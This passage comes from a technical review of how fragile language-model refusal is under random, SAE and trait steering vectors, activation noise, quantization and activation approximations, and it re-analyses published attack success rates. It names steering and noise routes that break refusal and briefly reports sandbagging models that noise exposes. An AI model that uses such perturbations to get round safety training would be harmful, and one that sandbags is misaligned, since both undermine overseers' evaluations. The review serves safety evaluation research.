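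A similar mismatch affects Gu and colleagues' conclusion that noise and GCG reinforce each other. GCG is a method that automatically optimizes text added to the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone succeeded on 14% of requests and the combination on 93%, but noise alone had an any-layer rate of 92% in the main experiment. In four of the six models they tested, the combination scored lower than noise alone. The comparison is rough, because the combined test used responses of only 20 tokens, but it gives little reason to think that GCG added much.

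### What the peak-layer rate still shows

The peak-layer rate counts one attempt per request, so a 5% false-positive rate can add at most about 5 points to the expected rate at any layer. Selecting the highest of many layers still biases the result upward to some extent. Even if noise had no effect at any layer, the measured rates would vary by chance and the highest would be above the true rate.

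If the layers varied independently, the highest rate among the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would average about 26%, but the measured rate was 42%. The measured rate was also well above chance in Llama-2-13B-Chat (23% against about 12%), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (33% against about 19%) and the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model (43% against about 13%). Selecting the layer with the highest rate doesn't explain the increase in these four models. It might in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the measured rate was 55% and chance would give 52%. This model already gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests without noise, so its any-layer rate of 100% is weak evidence that noise had much effect.

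These calculations assume the 100 requests are independent tests, which isn't entirely true. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% of AdvBench requests are nearly identical to at least one other. If the 100 requests carried as much information as 60 distinct ones, chance would give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a peak of about 28% instead of 26%, still well below 42%.

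The 42% varies within the 2026 version, which also gives this model's peak-layer rate as 41% in the comparison with gradient-based directions, 48% in the plot of individual layers, and 35% on the held-out part of the benchmark. The benchmark contains a different selection of cases, and differences in response length might explain some of the remaining variation. With the 56% and 65% from the other seeds, the results range from 35% to 65%. All are well above the 18% without noise, but the range is too wide for small differences between models to mean much.

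Gu and colleagues also tested two instruct models on three other sets of requests: AgentHarm (harmful tasks for AI agents), the Arabic part of XSafety, and the legality part of the Chinese benchmark Flames.

| Requests | Model | No noise | Any-layer rate | Peak-layer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 100% | 66% |
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46% | 100% | 59% |
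| XSafety (Arabic) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24% | 98% | 48% |
| XSafety (Arabic) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32% | 97% | 36% |
| Flames (legality) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29% | 100% | 39% |
| Flames (legality) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27% | 100% | 40% |

They describe the performance as comparable across domains and languages, which is true of the any-layer rates. The effect is weaker and less even in the peak-layer rates. Noise raised the rate by 30 points for Qwen on AgentHarm, but by less than 5 points for Llama on the Arabic requests. Selecting the best of 32 layers could produce an increase that small by itself.

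## Random and harmless steering directions that weaken refusal

When a study reports the highest success rate among many layers, that rate is partly inflated by the selection. Korznikov and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fixing the layer and averaging over many directions. They drew 1,000 random directions and added each one to a model's activations while the model answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud and malware. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but when steered, 4.6% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% from Qwen2.5-7B were harmful.

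### A thousand random directions

Korznikov and colleagues steered the middle layer with a coefficient (roughly the relative size of the added vector) of 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. These settings largely preserved general ability. Within each response, they added the same vector at every steered token rather than drawing new noise each time.

Each average covers 100,000 responses, so it is much more precise than a rate from 100 requests at one layer. But it does not measure the worst case.

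The judge, Qwen3-8B, had fairly strict instructions to label a response harmful only if it contained harmful content that carried out the request, and to label incoherent or repetitive responses safe. People reviewed one flagged response per request and agreed with 94 of the 100 labels, so false alarms add little to the rates. They didn't review responses that the judge had labelled safe, so the number of harmful responses it missed is unknown.

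Because the judge is strict, the rates also understate how often refusal failed. Under the definition of local robustness used here, a model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing, but this judge counts gibberish as safe. In an early test on a single request, the rate of harmful responses rose with the coefficient, then fell as the text became incoherent. The rate peaked at 4% for Falcon3-7B with a coefficient of 1 and reached 8% for Llama-3-8B with a coefficient of 2.

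The first version of the paper had higher figures for the full set of requests, 17% for Llama-3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B, with coefficients of 2 and 1.5. According to its abstract, random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. Korznikov and colleagues have since revised that range to between 1% and 13%. The lower steering strengths in the revised version probably explain much of the change, although in the first version they also steered an earlier layer and used an older Llama model. The revised figures are more relevant to local robustness because they come from much shorter vectors.

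### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Developers have little reason to steer with random vectors. A common source of meaningful ones is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

Nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any one activation. Each dictionary vector d is a feature that ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as Python programming. Adding d to the activations should make that concept more prominent in the response.

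Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with 353 of them led to harmful responses to at least five of the 100 requests, and the most effective feature succeeded on 35. In the same model, 387 of the random directions succeeded on at least five requests. The first version of the paper described SAE features as 2 to 4 percentage points more harmful than random directions, but the revised abstract calls their potential for harm comparable. The evidence therefore shows that a harmless label gives no protection, but not that harmless concepts are especially dangerous.

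One of the most effective features in the first version represented "brand identity". When Korznikov and colleagues applied it at the default strength through Goodfire's public interface, Llama sometimes wrote a disclaimer and then complied, or presented its answer as fiction. These are individual examples, but they show that the effect doesn't require an unusual experimental setup.

A direction that worked on one request usually failed on others. Korznikov and colleagues measured how often directions that had succeeded on a request in one category also succeeded in another. The rates were rarely much higher than the average for all directions. The counts for random directions fit this pattern. If every direction had an independent 3.8% chance of succeeding on each request, about 33% would succeed on five or more requests, and the actual figure for Qwen was 31%. For Llama, independence predicts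 49%, and the actual figure was 39%.

Successes on different requests aren't completely independent, at least for SAE features. Seven features succeeded on 25 or more requests, which would almost never happen by chance even if the average success rate were 10%. Still, steering vectors are hard to test because they transfer poorly between requests. Suppose a vector breaks refusal on exactly five of the 100 requests. A developer who tested it on ten requests chosen at random would miss all five 58% of the time.

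### Why the rates are so much lower than in the noise experiments

For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues reported an any-layer rate of 92% and a peak-layer rate of 42%. These figures are higher than 4.6% largely because the methods differ.

| | Gu and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Success at any of 32 layers, or at the most vulnerable one | Average over 1,000 directions at one layer |
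| Harmful responses without disturbance | 18% | 0% |
| Relative size | 1 | About 0.75 |
| Tokens | Last position, at each generation step | All in the prompt and answer, except special tokens |
| Judge's standard | Relevant and unsafe, harmful or inappropriate | Harmful content that carries out the request |
| Response length | 50 tokens in the benchmark | Not stated, but the examples are much longer |

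The choice of measure can account for most of the difference between the per-attempt success rate and the any-layer rate. If each attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on 78% of requests. For Qwen, 28 attempts at 3.8% would give 66%. Gu and colleagues measured 80% in their main experiment and 89% in their comparison with gradient-based directions.

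The peak-layer rate allows only one attempt per request, so it needs a different explanation. Strength is part of it. In the linear picture, a failure rate of 4.6% means that the margin m is 1.69 standard deviations of the noise's effect. With d = 4,096 and a relative size of 0.75,

m ≈ 1.69 × 0.75 / 64 ≈ 0.02,

or 2% of the activation's length. Raising the relative size to 1 would then raise the failure rate to about 10%. If the model also answers 18% of requests harmfully without noise, the total comes to about 26%, and the highest of 32 independent layers would average about 35%. The measured peak-layer rates for this model ranged from 35% to 65% across runs. The same steps give 37% for Qwen, where the measured rate was 43% in the main experiment and 45% in the comparison with gradient-based directions.

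This agreement is encouraging, but the linear formula probably overstates the effect of steering strength. It predicts a failure rate of about 28% for Qwen at a coefficient of 1.5. Korznikov and colleagues measured 10% in the first version of their paper, though they steered at an earlier layer and counted gibberish as safe. If the formula does overstate the effect, other differences explain more of the gap.

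The two studies' results may well differ because their judges used different criteria. Gu and colleagues counted a single sentence announcing a guide to the requested topic as a success. Korznikov and colleagues instructed their judge to treat an affirmative answer without harmful content as safe, so the same sentence would probably not have counted. Response length makes this difference larger. A 50-token response often ends soon after the opening, while a longer one gives the model room to provide real content, return to refusing, or become incoherent.

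The effect of the choice of tokens is harder to predict. Disturbing the whole prompt affects more positions at once, but if Gu and colleagues drew fresh noise for each generated token, refusal could fail at any token in the opening. A 4.6% chance of failure at each of five tokens, if independent, gives a 21% chance of at least one failure. Korznikov and colleagues left special tokens undisturbed, which may also have protected refusal, since some of the refusal signal appears at the template tokens after the request.

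The two studies are therefore compatible. A failure rate of around 4% is the better estimate for a single random direction at a strength that preserves general ability. The higher figures come from stronger noise, many attempts and a more lenient definition of failure.

### Steering vectors for ordinary traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* examines directions that someone might use deliberately. The researchers built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate. For each trait, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions twice, once with an answer that showed the trait and once with an answer that didn't, and averaged the difference between the activations at the answer letter. They then steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with these vectors scaled by factors from −1.5 to 1.5.

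On plain JailbreakBench requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The abstract's larger figures, a rise of up to 57 points and a fall of up to 50, come from requests combined with simple jailbreak templates. Many of these combined requests still failed without steering, so the template may have moved the activation closer to the boundary, where a smaller shift from the vector would be enough to cross it. If so, the large changes are poor evidence of how robust refusal is on ordinary harmful requests.

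Steering towards sycophancy or self-awareness generally made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AIs made them more likely to refuse. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. Qwen models also refused harmless requests less often with the self-awareness vector and much more often with the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights.

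A trait's effect on safety was thus hard to predict from its meaning, but the cosine similarity between its vector and the refusal direction was a good guide. On plain requests, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success rate per unit of steering was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. With one of the templates, it was −0.92 or stronger in five models but close to zero in the smallest. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

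A general loss of ability is also an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't explain why some vectors strengthen refusal. However, the vectors lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%, a larger change than the paper's summary of "typically below 5%" suggests.

### Shifts in the first tokens and in hidden states

Developers may also steer a model to make it more useful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors for this purpose on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. A compliance vector was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and a JSON vector to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked. For example, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%.

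Both vectors also made harmful responses more common on the 400 requests in HarmBench. The compliance vector raised the rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%. The version of *Steering Externalities* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 extends the claim to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

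The "benign" compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so its effect is less surprising than the label suggests. To build it, Xiong and colleagues paired harmless instructions with refusing and complying answers, found the main direction separating the two kinds of answer, and pointed it away from refusal. The JSON vector is a better test of whether an unrelated direction can weaken refusal, and its effect was smaller and depended heavily on the judge. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on another set of harmful prompts, SorryBench.

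| Judge | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refusal classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral model | 86% | 30% | 83% |

The two judges' results for the unsteered model differ by 61 percentage points. Both show a clear drop with the compliance vector, but only a two- or three-point drop with the JSON vector.

To find where in the response steering acts, Xiong and colleagues collected 125 harmful responses from another model and computed the KL divergence between the original and steered models at each token. It was highest over the first few tokens, then quickly fell to a lower, steady level. This fits the earlier account of shallow alignment, in which a model that starts without a refusal tends to continue without one. But the compliance vector came from contrasting refusing and complying answers, so an early shift is almost inevitable. Steering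 towards JSON can also change the first token for a reason unrelated to safety, since JSON usually starts with a bracket. The divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, but not whether refusals became less likely.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether steering changes how the model represents harmful prompts. They plotted activations from layer 30 with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbouring points together. After steering, 60.8% of harmful prompts with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector fell on the harmless side of a line drawn between the harmful and harmless groups.

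These percentages don't measure a safety margin. t-SNE distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues call the boundary only illustrative. The plots also don't predict behaviour. Nearly equal shares of prompts crossed the line under the two vectors, yet the compliance vector reduced refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 or 56 points, depending on the judge, and the JSON vector by two or three. A more informative measurement would compare how far each vector lowers the refusal score in the model's original activation space. That drop could differ greatly between two vectors that look alike in a t-SNE plot.

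### Does the refusal direction explain the failures?

According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, trait vectors weaken refusal because they partly point against the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between that direction and their most harmful SAE features, and concluded that these features weaken refusal by interfering with the model in a more complex way.

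The trait study tested its explanation by removing the overlap. If r is the refusal direction with length 1 and v is a steering vector, the corrected vector is

v − (v · r) r,

which is perpendicular to r. The table shows the average size of the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, before and after this correction.

| Model | Plain requests | With a required opening sentence | With a ban on refusal phrases |
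|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 |

The correction removed only 15% to 25% of the effect in most models, which supports a limited causal role for the refusal direction. If the overlap were the whole cause, the corrected vectors would have had no effect. On plain requests, the remaining changes are one to three responses out of 100, and some of that could be chance. The changes of 10 to 17 points under the templates are too large to be explained by chance.

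The strong correlation is consistent with this, because vectors that point against r may also point against other directions that support refusal. The overlap with r would then predict the total effect while causing only part of it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* suggests this explanation, and its published version accordingly refers to a refusal "subspace". The paper also suggests that later layers may turn a perpendicular vector back into one that opposes refusal.

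The evidence from Korznikov and colleagues is also weaker than it first appears. They found that the 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction. That is close to zero, but the linear picture requires only a small cosine. A vector of relative size 0.75 crosses a margin of 2% if its cosine with the refusal direction is below −0.026, which is an angle of 91.5°. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.016 in size, and about one in 22 falls below −0.026. Random directions could therefore work through the refusal direction even though they almost never lie close to it.

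The signs of the similarities are more informative than their average, because if all the failures came from one direction, every successful vector would have to point against it. Of the seven highly harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues list, four have slightly positive cosines and three have slightly negative ones. The feature that succeeded on 35 requests has a cosine of 0.005. This is good evidence that these features don't all work by lowering the score along that direction. The test covered only SAE features, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of random directions.

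Poor transfer between requests is stronger evidence against a single shared direction. If refusal depended linearly on one direction, a vector that broke one refusal would also break every refusal with a narrower margin. If all the margins were equal, 46 of the 1,000 random vectors would have broken all 100 refusals in Llama and the rest would have broken none. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency for vectors that worked on harder requests to work on easier ones too. But they also found that weak directions can combine into a stronger one that works on other requests, which suggests that the directions share a small component.

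These results could be explained if each request has its own most sensitive direction and these directions overlap only partly. The refusal direction, which is a difference between average activations, would capture what they have in common. Trait vectors that oppose it would then slightly weaken many refusals, especially when a jailbreak template has already weakened them. A random vector would break whichever refusals happened to be sensitive to it. This explanation is an inference from which steering attempts succeeded, since neither study measured the most sensitive direction for each request.

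It also changes the meaning of the 2% margin. The calculation requires only one sensitive direction per request, and that direction can differ between requests, so it doesn't imply that a 2% push along the refusal direction would end a typical refusal. Several results suggest that a much larger push is necessary.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. Its activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the rate of 3.8% at a coefficient of 0.5 implies a margin of about 1.5%. At a multiplier of 1.5, a trait vector a tenth as long as the activation, with a cosine of −0.2 to the refusal direction, would move the activation against refusal by 3% of its length, twice the implied margin. If that margin applied to the refusal direction, such a vector would end most refusals, but the average change on plain requests was only 2.9 points. Either the trait vectors are much shorter or less opposed to the refusal direction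 than in this example, or the margin along that direction is wider.

Results with the compliance vector support the same conclusion. Xiong and colleagues added this vector at nine layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a coefficient of 1.3. They found it by principal component analysis, which normally gives vectors of length 1. If the activations had a length of 20, each addition would be 6.5% of that length, more than three times the 2% margin inferred from random directions for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, the model gave no harmful response to more than 60% of the HarmBench requests.

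Experiments that remove the refusal direction entirely often disturb activations even more. If an activation's cosine with that direction is 0.2, removing the direction changes the activation by 20% of its norm, ten times the implied margin.

The 2% figure could also be wrong for every direction, because it assumes that a random vector ends a refusal only through its component along one sensitive direction. A vector of relative size 0.75 turns the activation by about 37°, which may slightly disrupt many later computations, and the combined effect could end the refusal. In that case, a short perturbation that ends refusal need not exist. Without the linear assumption, the random directions show only that, for the requests where refusal failed, the robust radius is at most about 0.75 of the activation's length in Llama and 0.5 in Qwen, when the limit applies to every steered token.

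## Noise, quantization and other ordinary disturbances

Activations can change even when nobody applies a steering vector. To reduce computing costs, companies and hobbyists often run a modified version of the model its developer tested, with its numbers rounded or part of its computation left out. These changes introduce small errors at many layers at once.

### Where the errors come from

In four-bit quantization, one unusually large entry can cause many small ones to be rounded to zero. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software chooses a step size and rounds every entry to a multiple of it. Suppose the multiples run from −7 to 7 times the step, and the largest entry has to fit. If the largest entry is 7, the step is 1 and an entry of 2.4 becomes 2. If the largest entry is 70, the step is 10 and every entry between −5 and 5 becomes 0.

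To limit this, most software splits the weights into small groups, each with its own step. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) mainly tested a format with groups of 64 weights, where each group's extra numbers raise the average from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight. Models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies because these take up about a quarter of the original's space.

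*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied seven methods that approximate activations. Two quantize activations. A third, TEAL, sets the smallest entries to zero so that the computer can skip the matching weights, which nearly doubles the speed when half the entries are zero. The other four are for private inference, where a model processes encrypted input. They replace functions such as GELU, which feed-forward layers use, with polynomials, because the original functions are very slow to compute under encryption.

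### Harmful responses under approximation

Zhang and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits and gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 520 AdvBench requests. The judge was a HarmBench classifier that they had trained further on 120 hand-labelled responses, because the original sometimes mistook a cooperative tone for harmful content. To check whether the model still worked, they measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text:

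perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1)))

The sum runs over the n tokens of the text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Approximation | Perplexity | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| Smallest 10% of entries set to zero | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| Smallest 25% | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| Smallest 50% | 8.57 | 57.1% |
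| Smallest 90% | 206.47 | About 0% |
| 8-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| 4-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| Private inference (BumbleBee) | 11.28 | 20.6% |
| Private inference (Iron) | 43.74 | 58.1% |

The TEAL rows are the most striking because the perturbations are small. The inputs to the feed-forward part roughly follow a normal distribution, so setting the smallest tenth of them to zero creates an error only about 2% as long as the input vector. The error is about 9% for a quarter of the entries and about 27% for half. Errors of about 2% thus raised the number of harmful responses from 1 to 26 without changing the perplexity. They occur in every layer, which makes the total disturbance larger, but they are still far smaller than the noise Gu and colleagues used.

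To test other models, Zhang and colleagues measured the errors the approximations cause, imitated them with random noise, and looked for the noise level that produced the most harmful responses. Across ten models of roughly 4 to 47 billion parameters, noise at the input of the feed-forward part raised the rate of harmful responses to between 37.5% (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and 88.3% (Zephyr-7B-β). Choosing the worst noise level inflates these rates slightly, but with 520 requests it can't explain increases this large.

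A bigger concern is the prompt format. All ten models received the requests in the same generic instruction-and-response template instead of the chat templates they were trained with. Part of the refusal signal appears at the chat template's tokens, as described earlier. Without noise, the models in most cases still refused nearly everything, but the unfamiliar template could have left their activations closer to the boundary. The rates may therefore overstate the risk for a model in normal use.

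### Early layers

Zhang and colleagues also varied which layers received the noise. They concluded that errors in the first four to seven layers, depending on the model, reduce safety the most, and that errors in later layers have little effect. The test is described inconsistently, because in the formula noise is added to the first k layers, while in the text it is added from layer k onwards. Either version could show that early layers matter, but both change the number of disturbed layers along with their position.

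The training experiments support the conclusion better. Adding noise only to the early layers during safety training made models much more resistant to noise afterwards, and adding it only to the other layers had little effect.

Liu and colleagues got a different answer when they disturbed the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the alignment loss rose. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the four most sensitive layers were 12, 24, 29 and 31. Gu and colleagues also found their highest success rates in middle and later layers. Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the noise. Zhang and colleagues used the same absolute noise level at every layer, which is a larger relative disturbance in layers with small activations. Noise in an early layer also passes through more of the network and can build up.

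Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because noise moves harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average cosine similarity among activations from harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and the two groups overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. But independent noise lowers the similarity between any two vectors. Noise of relative size c divides the cosine by about 1 + c², so a relative size of 0.55 would produce this drop whatever the prompts were about. The drop shows that the harmful activations became more scattered, but not that they moved towards the harmless ones.

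### Does refusal fail before other abilities?

Zhang and colleagues argue that noise can make a model unsafe while leaving it useful. Their headline example is poorly chosen. They report that noise raised the rate of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 69.2% "while having almost no impact on utility", but perplexity also rose from 8.05 to 14.79. The table's row for 50% of entries is better evidence, with 57.1% harmful responses at a perplexity of 8.57. Some of the other models are also better examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 1.3% to 56.7% harmful responses while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. At the worst noise level, perplexity rose by less than 15% in five of the ten models and by 66% to 269% in the other five.

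Perplexity is a lenient test, however. It averages over thousands of tokens, and the model receives the correct preceding text each time, so one mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. A refusal can depend on a single early token, and after a different opening the model continues from its own altered text. Early errors also carry forward in multi-step arithmetic, so it would be a fairer comparison with refusal.

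Liu and colleagues measured the HarmBench success rate, accuracy on 11 standard tasks, and perplexity. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the HarmBench success rate from 10.7% to 21.0%, while average accuracy fell from 67.8% to 65.3%. Adding noise to the activations at 0.10 of their standard deviation raised the success rate to 25.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.9% and perplexity nearly doubled.

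The success rate more than doubled in the second case, but it started low, so even a modest loss of refusals multiplies it. Comparing the raw scores therefore makes the loss of safety look much larger than the loss of accuracy. For a more even comparison, the table divides each score by its undisturbed value, as proposed earlier. The scores are task accuracy and the share of responses that the HarmBench classifier did not label harmful.

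| Disturbance | Perplexity | Safe responses kept | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 88% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 83% | 83% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 96% | 96% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 89% | 89% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 83% | 84% |
| Strong weight noise | 20.8 | 93% | 88% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits was the only disturbance that damaged safety clearly more than accuracy. Under activation noise, safety and accuracy fell together. The accuracy column understates the loss, because a model can earn some points by guessing. A Qwen2-7B model that quantization had completely broken, with a perplexity above 3,000, still scored 31%. If accuracy is measured from that 31% baseline, activation noise at 0.10 removed about 30% of Llama's accuracy and 17% of its safe responses.

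The results here also depend on the judge. Llama Guard, another safety classifier, labelled 37.3% of the responses unsafe at a noise level of 0.10. That is a loss of 32% of the safe responses, about the same as the loss of accuracy. The judges also disagreed about the broken Qwen2 model's responses. The HarmBench classifier found none of them harmful, Llama Guard flagged 72%, and a search for refusal phrases counted all of them as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier counts gibberish as safe, so the table's figures for safe responses can overstate how many refusals survive.

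Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was more fragile than safety in the working version of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Activation noise at 0.15 lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 57.0%, while the HarmBench success rate rose only from 29.7% to 33.9%. With 4-bit weights, the success rate fell slightly, to 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model and reported an increase from 0.4% to 52.2%. The two studies used different requests, judges and templates, and added noise in different places. The much higher starting rate in Liu and colleagues also suggests that the model wouldn't refuse many of the HarmBench requests even without noise.

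A third study's results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models and found that harmful output rose by up to 27% while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. The size of the effect is unclear because the abstract doesn't specify whether the 27% is a relative increase, which would raise a rate of 10% to 12.7%, or an increase in percentage points, which would raise it to 37%. The result on reasoning is more informative, because reasoning requires a model to build on its own text, which makes it a harder test than perplexity.

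Noise may also disrupt behaviours other than refusal, such as sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* found that adding noise to the weights made ordinary models worse but often improved the scores of models that were sandbagging. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance while leaving much of the underlying ability in place. This fits the earlier suggestion that noise easily disturbs a learned choice between two fluent responses, whether or not the choice concerns safety.

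The studies show that refusal can fail first, but not that it generally does. The evidence is strongest in the models whose perplexity hardly changed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the evidence comes from a single 4-bit version, and other 4-bit versions might behave differently.

### Rounding can also strengthen refusal

Kaya studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to find out whether the effect of 4-bit rounding depends on the particular rounding errors or only on their size. In one test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 45.0% of them in its original form and 34.8% after 4-bit rounding. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The other two models showed no significant change.

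In the other test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct then produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. With human labels, the difference was larger, at 19.4 percentage points, but the interval was wide (6.0 to 33.4). Neither of the other models changed significantly.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with others of the same size, either the real errors in shuffled order or Gaussian noise. Individual replacements moved the refusal rate by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and scaling them changed behaviour almost in proportion. Even at half their size, the real errors made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, though they hardly affected its predictions on ordinary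 text.

This is roughly what the linear example predicts, because reversing the errors reverses the change in the refusal score, so random errors raise the score as often as they lower it. The plateaus described earlier could still exist, because the average over hundreds of prompts would change smoothly even if each prompt flipped abruptly, as long as they flipped at different points.

It also suggests why noise seemed only to weaken refusal in most of the other experiments. When a model already refuses almost every request, a disturbance can reduce refusals but can hardly increase them. Kaya's jailbreak prompts started near 45% compliance, which left room for change in both directions. A rise in compliance from near zero therefore shows that some refusals had narrow margins, but not that noise generally pushes activations towards compliance.

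With the compliant opening supplied, rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the judge's label for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests in the three models. The changes went both ways, and none of the overall rates shifted significantly. The behaviour on those requests was therefore not locally robust, even to very small errors, but a safety test that reports only the average would not detect these changes.

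Other studies also found that these disturbances can make models refuse more or less often. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the share of safe test requests that Qwen2.5-0.5B refused by 22.4 percentage points and lowered it by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. No 8-bit version changed significantly. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested models that pass activations through the same layers several times. Under moderate noise, the versions trained to reason refused more often because they skipped their reasoning and gave a one-line refusal. Stronger noise stopped some refusals, but the models then produced broken or irrelevant text rather than harmful answers.

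Mixture-of-experts models also save computation, by using only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. *SafeStart* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 1.3% with eight active experts, 2.5% with four and 31.6% with two. But when the prompts included an instruction not to refuse, cutting the number from eight to four lowered the rate from 10.0% to 3.2%. With two experts, the model also gave 67 degenerate responses, so the increase there partly reflects general damage to the model.

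Neither the number of bits nor the loss of ability predicts how a particular quantized version will behave. Of the formats Kaya tested in all three models, MXFP4 did the most damage to predictions on ordinary text, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful responses almost unchanged and made Llama-3.2-3B refuse more often. Q4_K_M, a popular format from the llama.cpp project, shifted neither model's behaviour. Movement along the refusal direction didn't predict behaviour any better, since versions moved along it whether or not their behaviour had changed. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each version with its original. That seems right, and the comparison should include harmless requests.

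### Training against noise and rounding

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusal more robust by changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights θ. Zeroth-order optimization instead evaluates the loss f at two nearby points and estimates the gradient as

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v,

where v is a random vector and β a small number. Averaged over many v, this is the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of f over the neighbourhood of θ. A model can sit at a point where the ordinary gradient is zero while the loss rises steeply a short distance away, and the smoothed loss still gives training a reason to move. Liu and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small step then improves average robustness to weight noise. The proof assumes that ordinary training has fully converged, which 100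 steps on 800 examples may not achieve, and it doesn't cover noise in activations.

They ran those 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then ten zeroth-order steps on the four most sensitive layers. The table shows HarmBench success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Disturbance | Original | After ordinary training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
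| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

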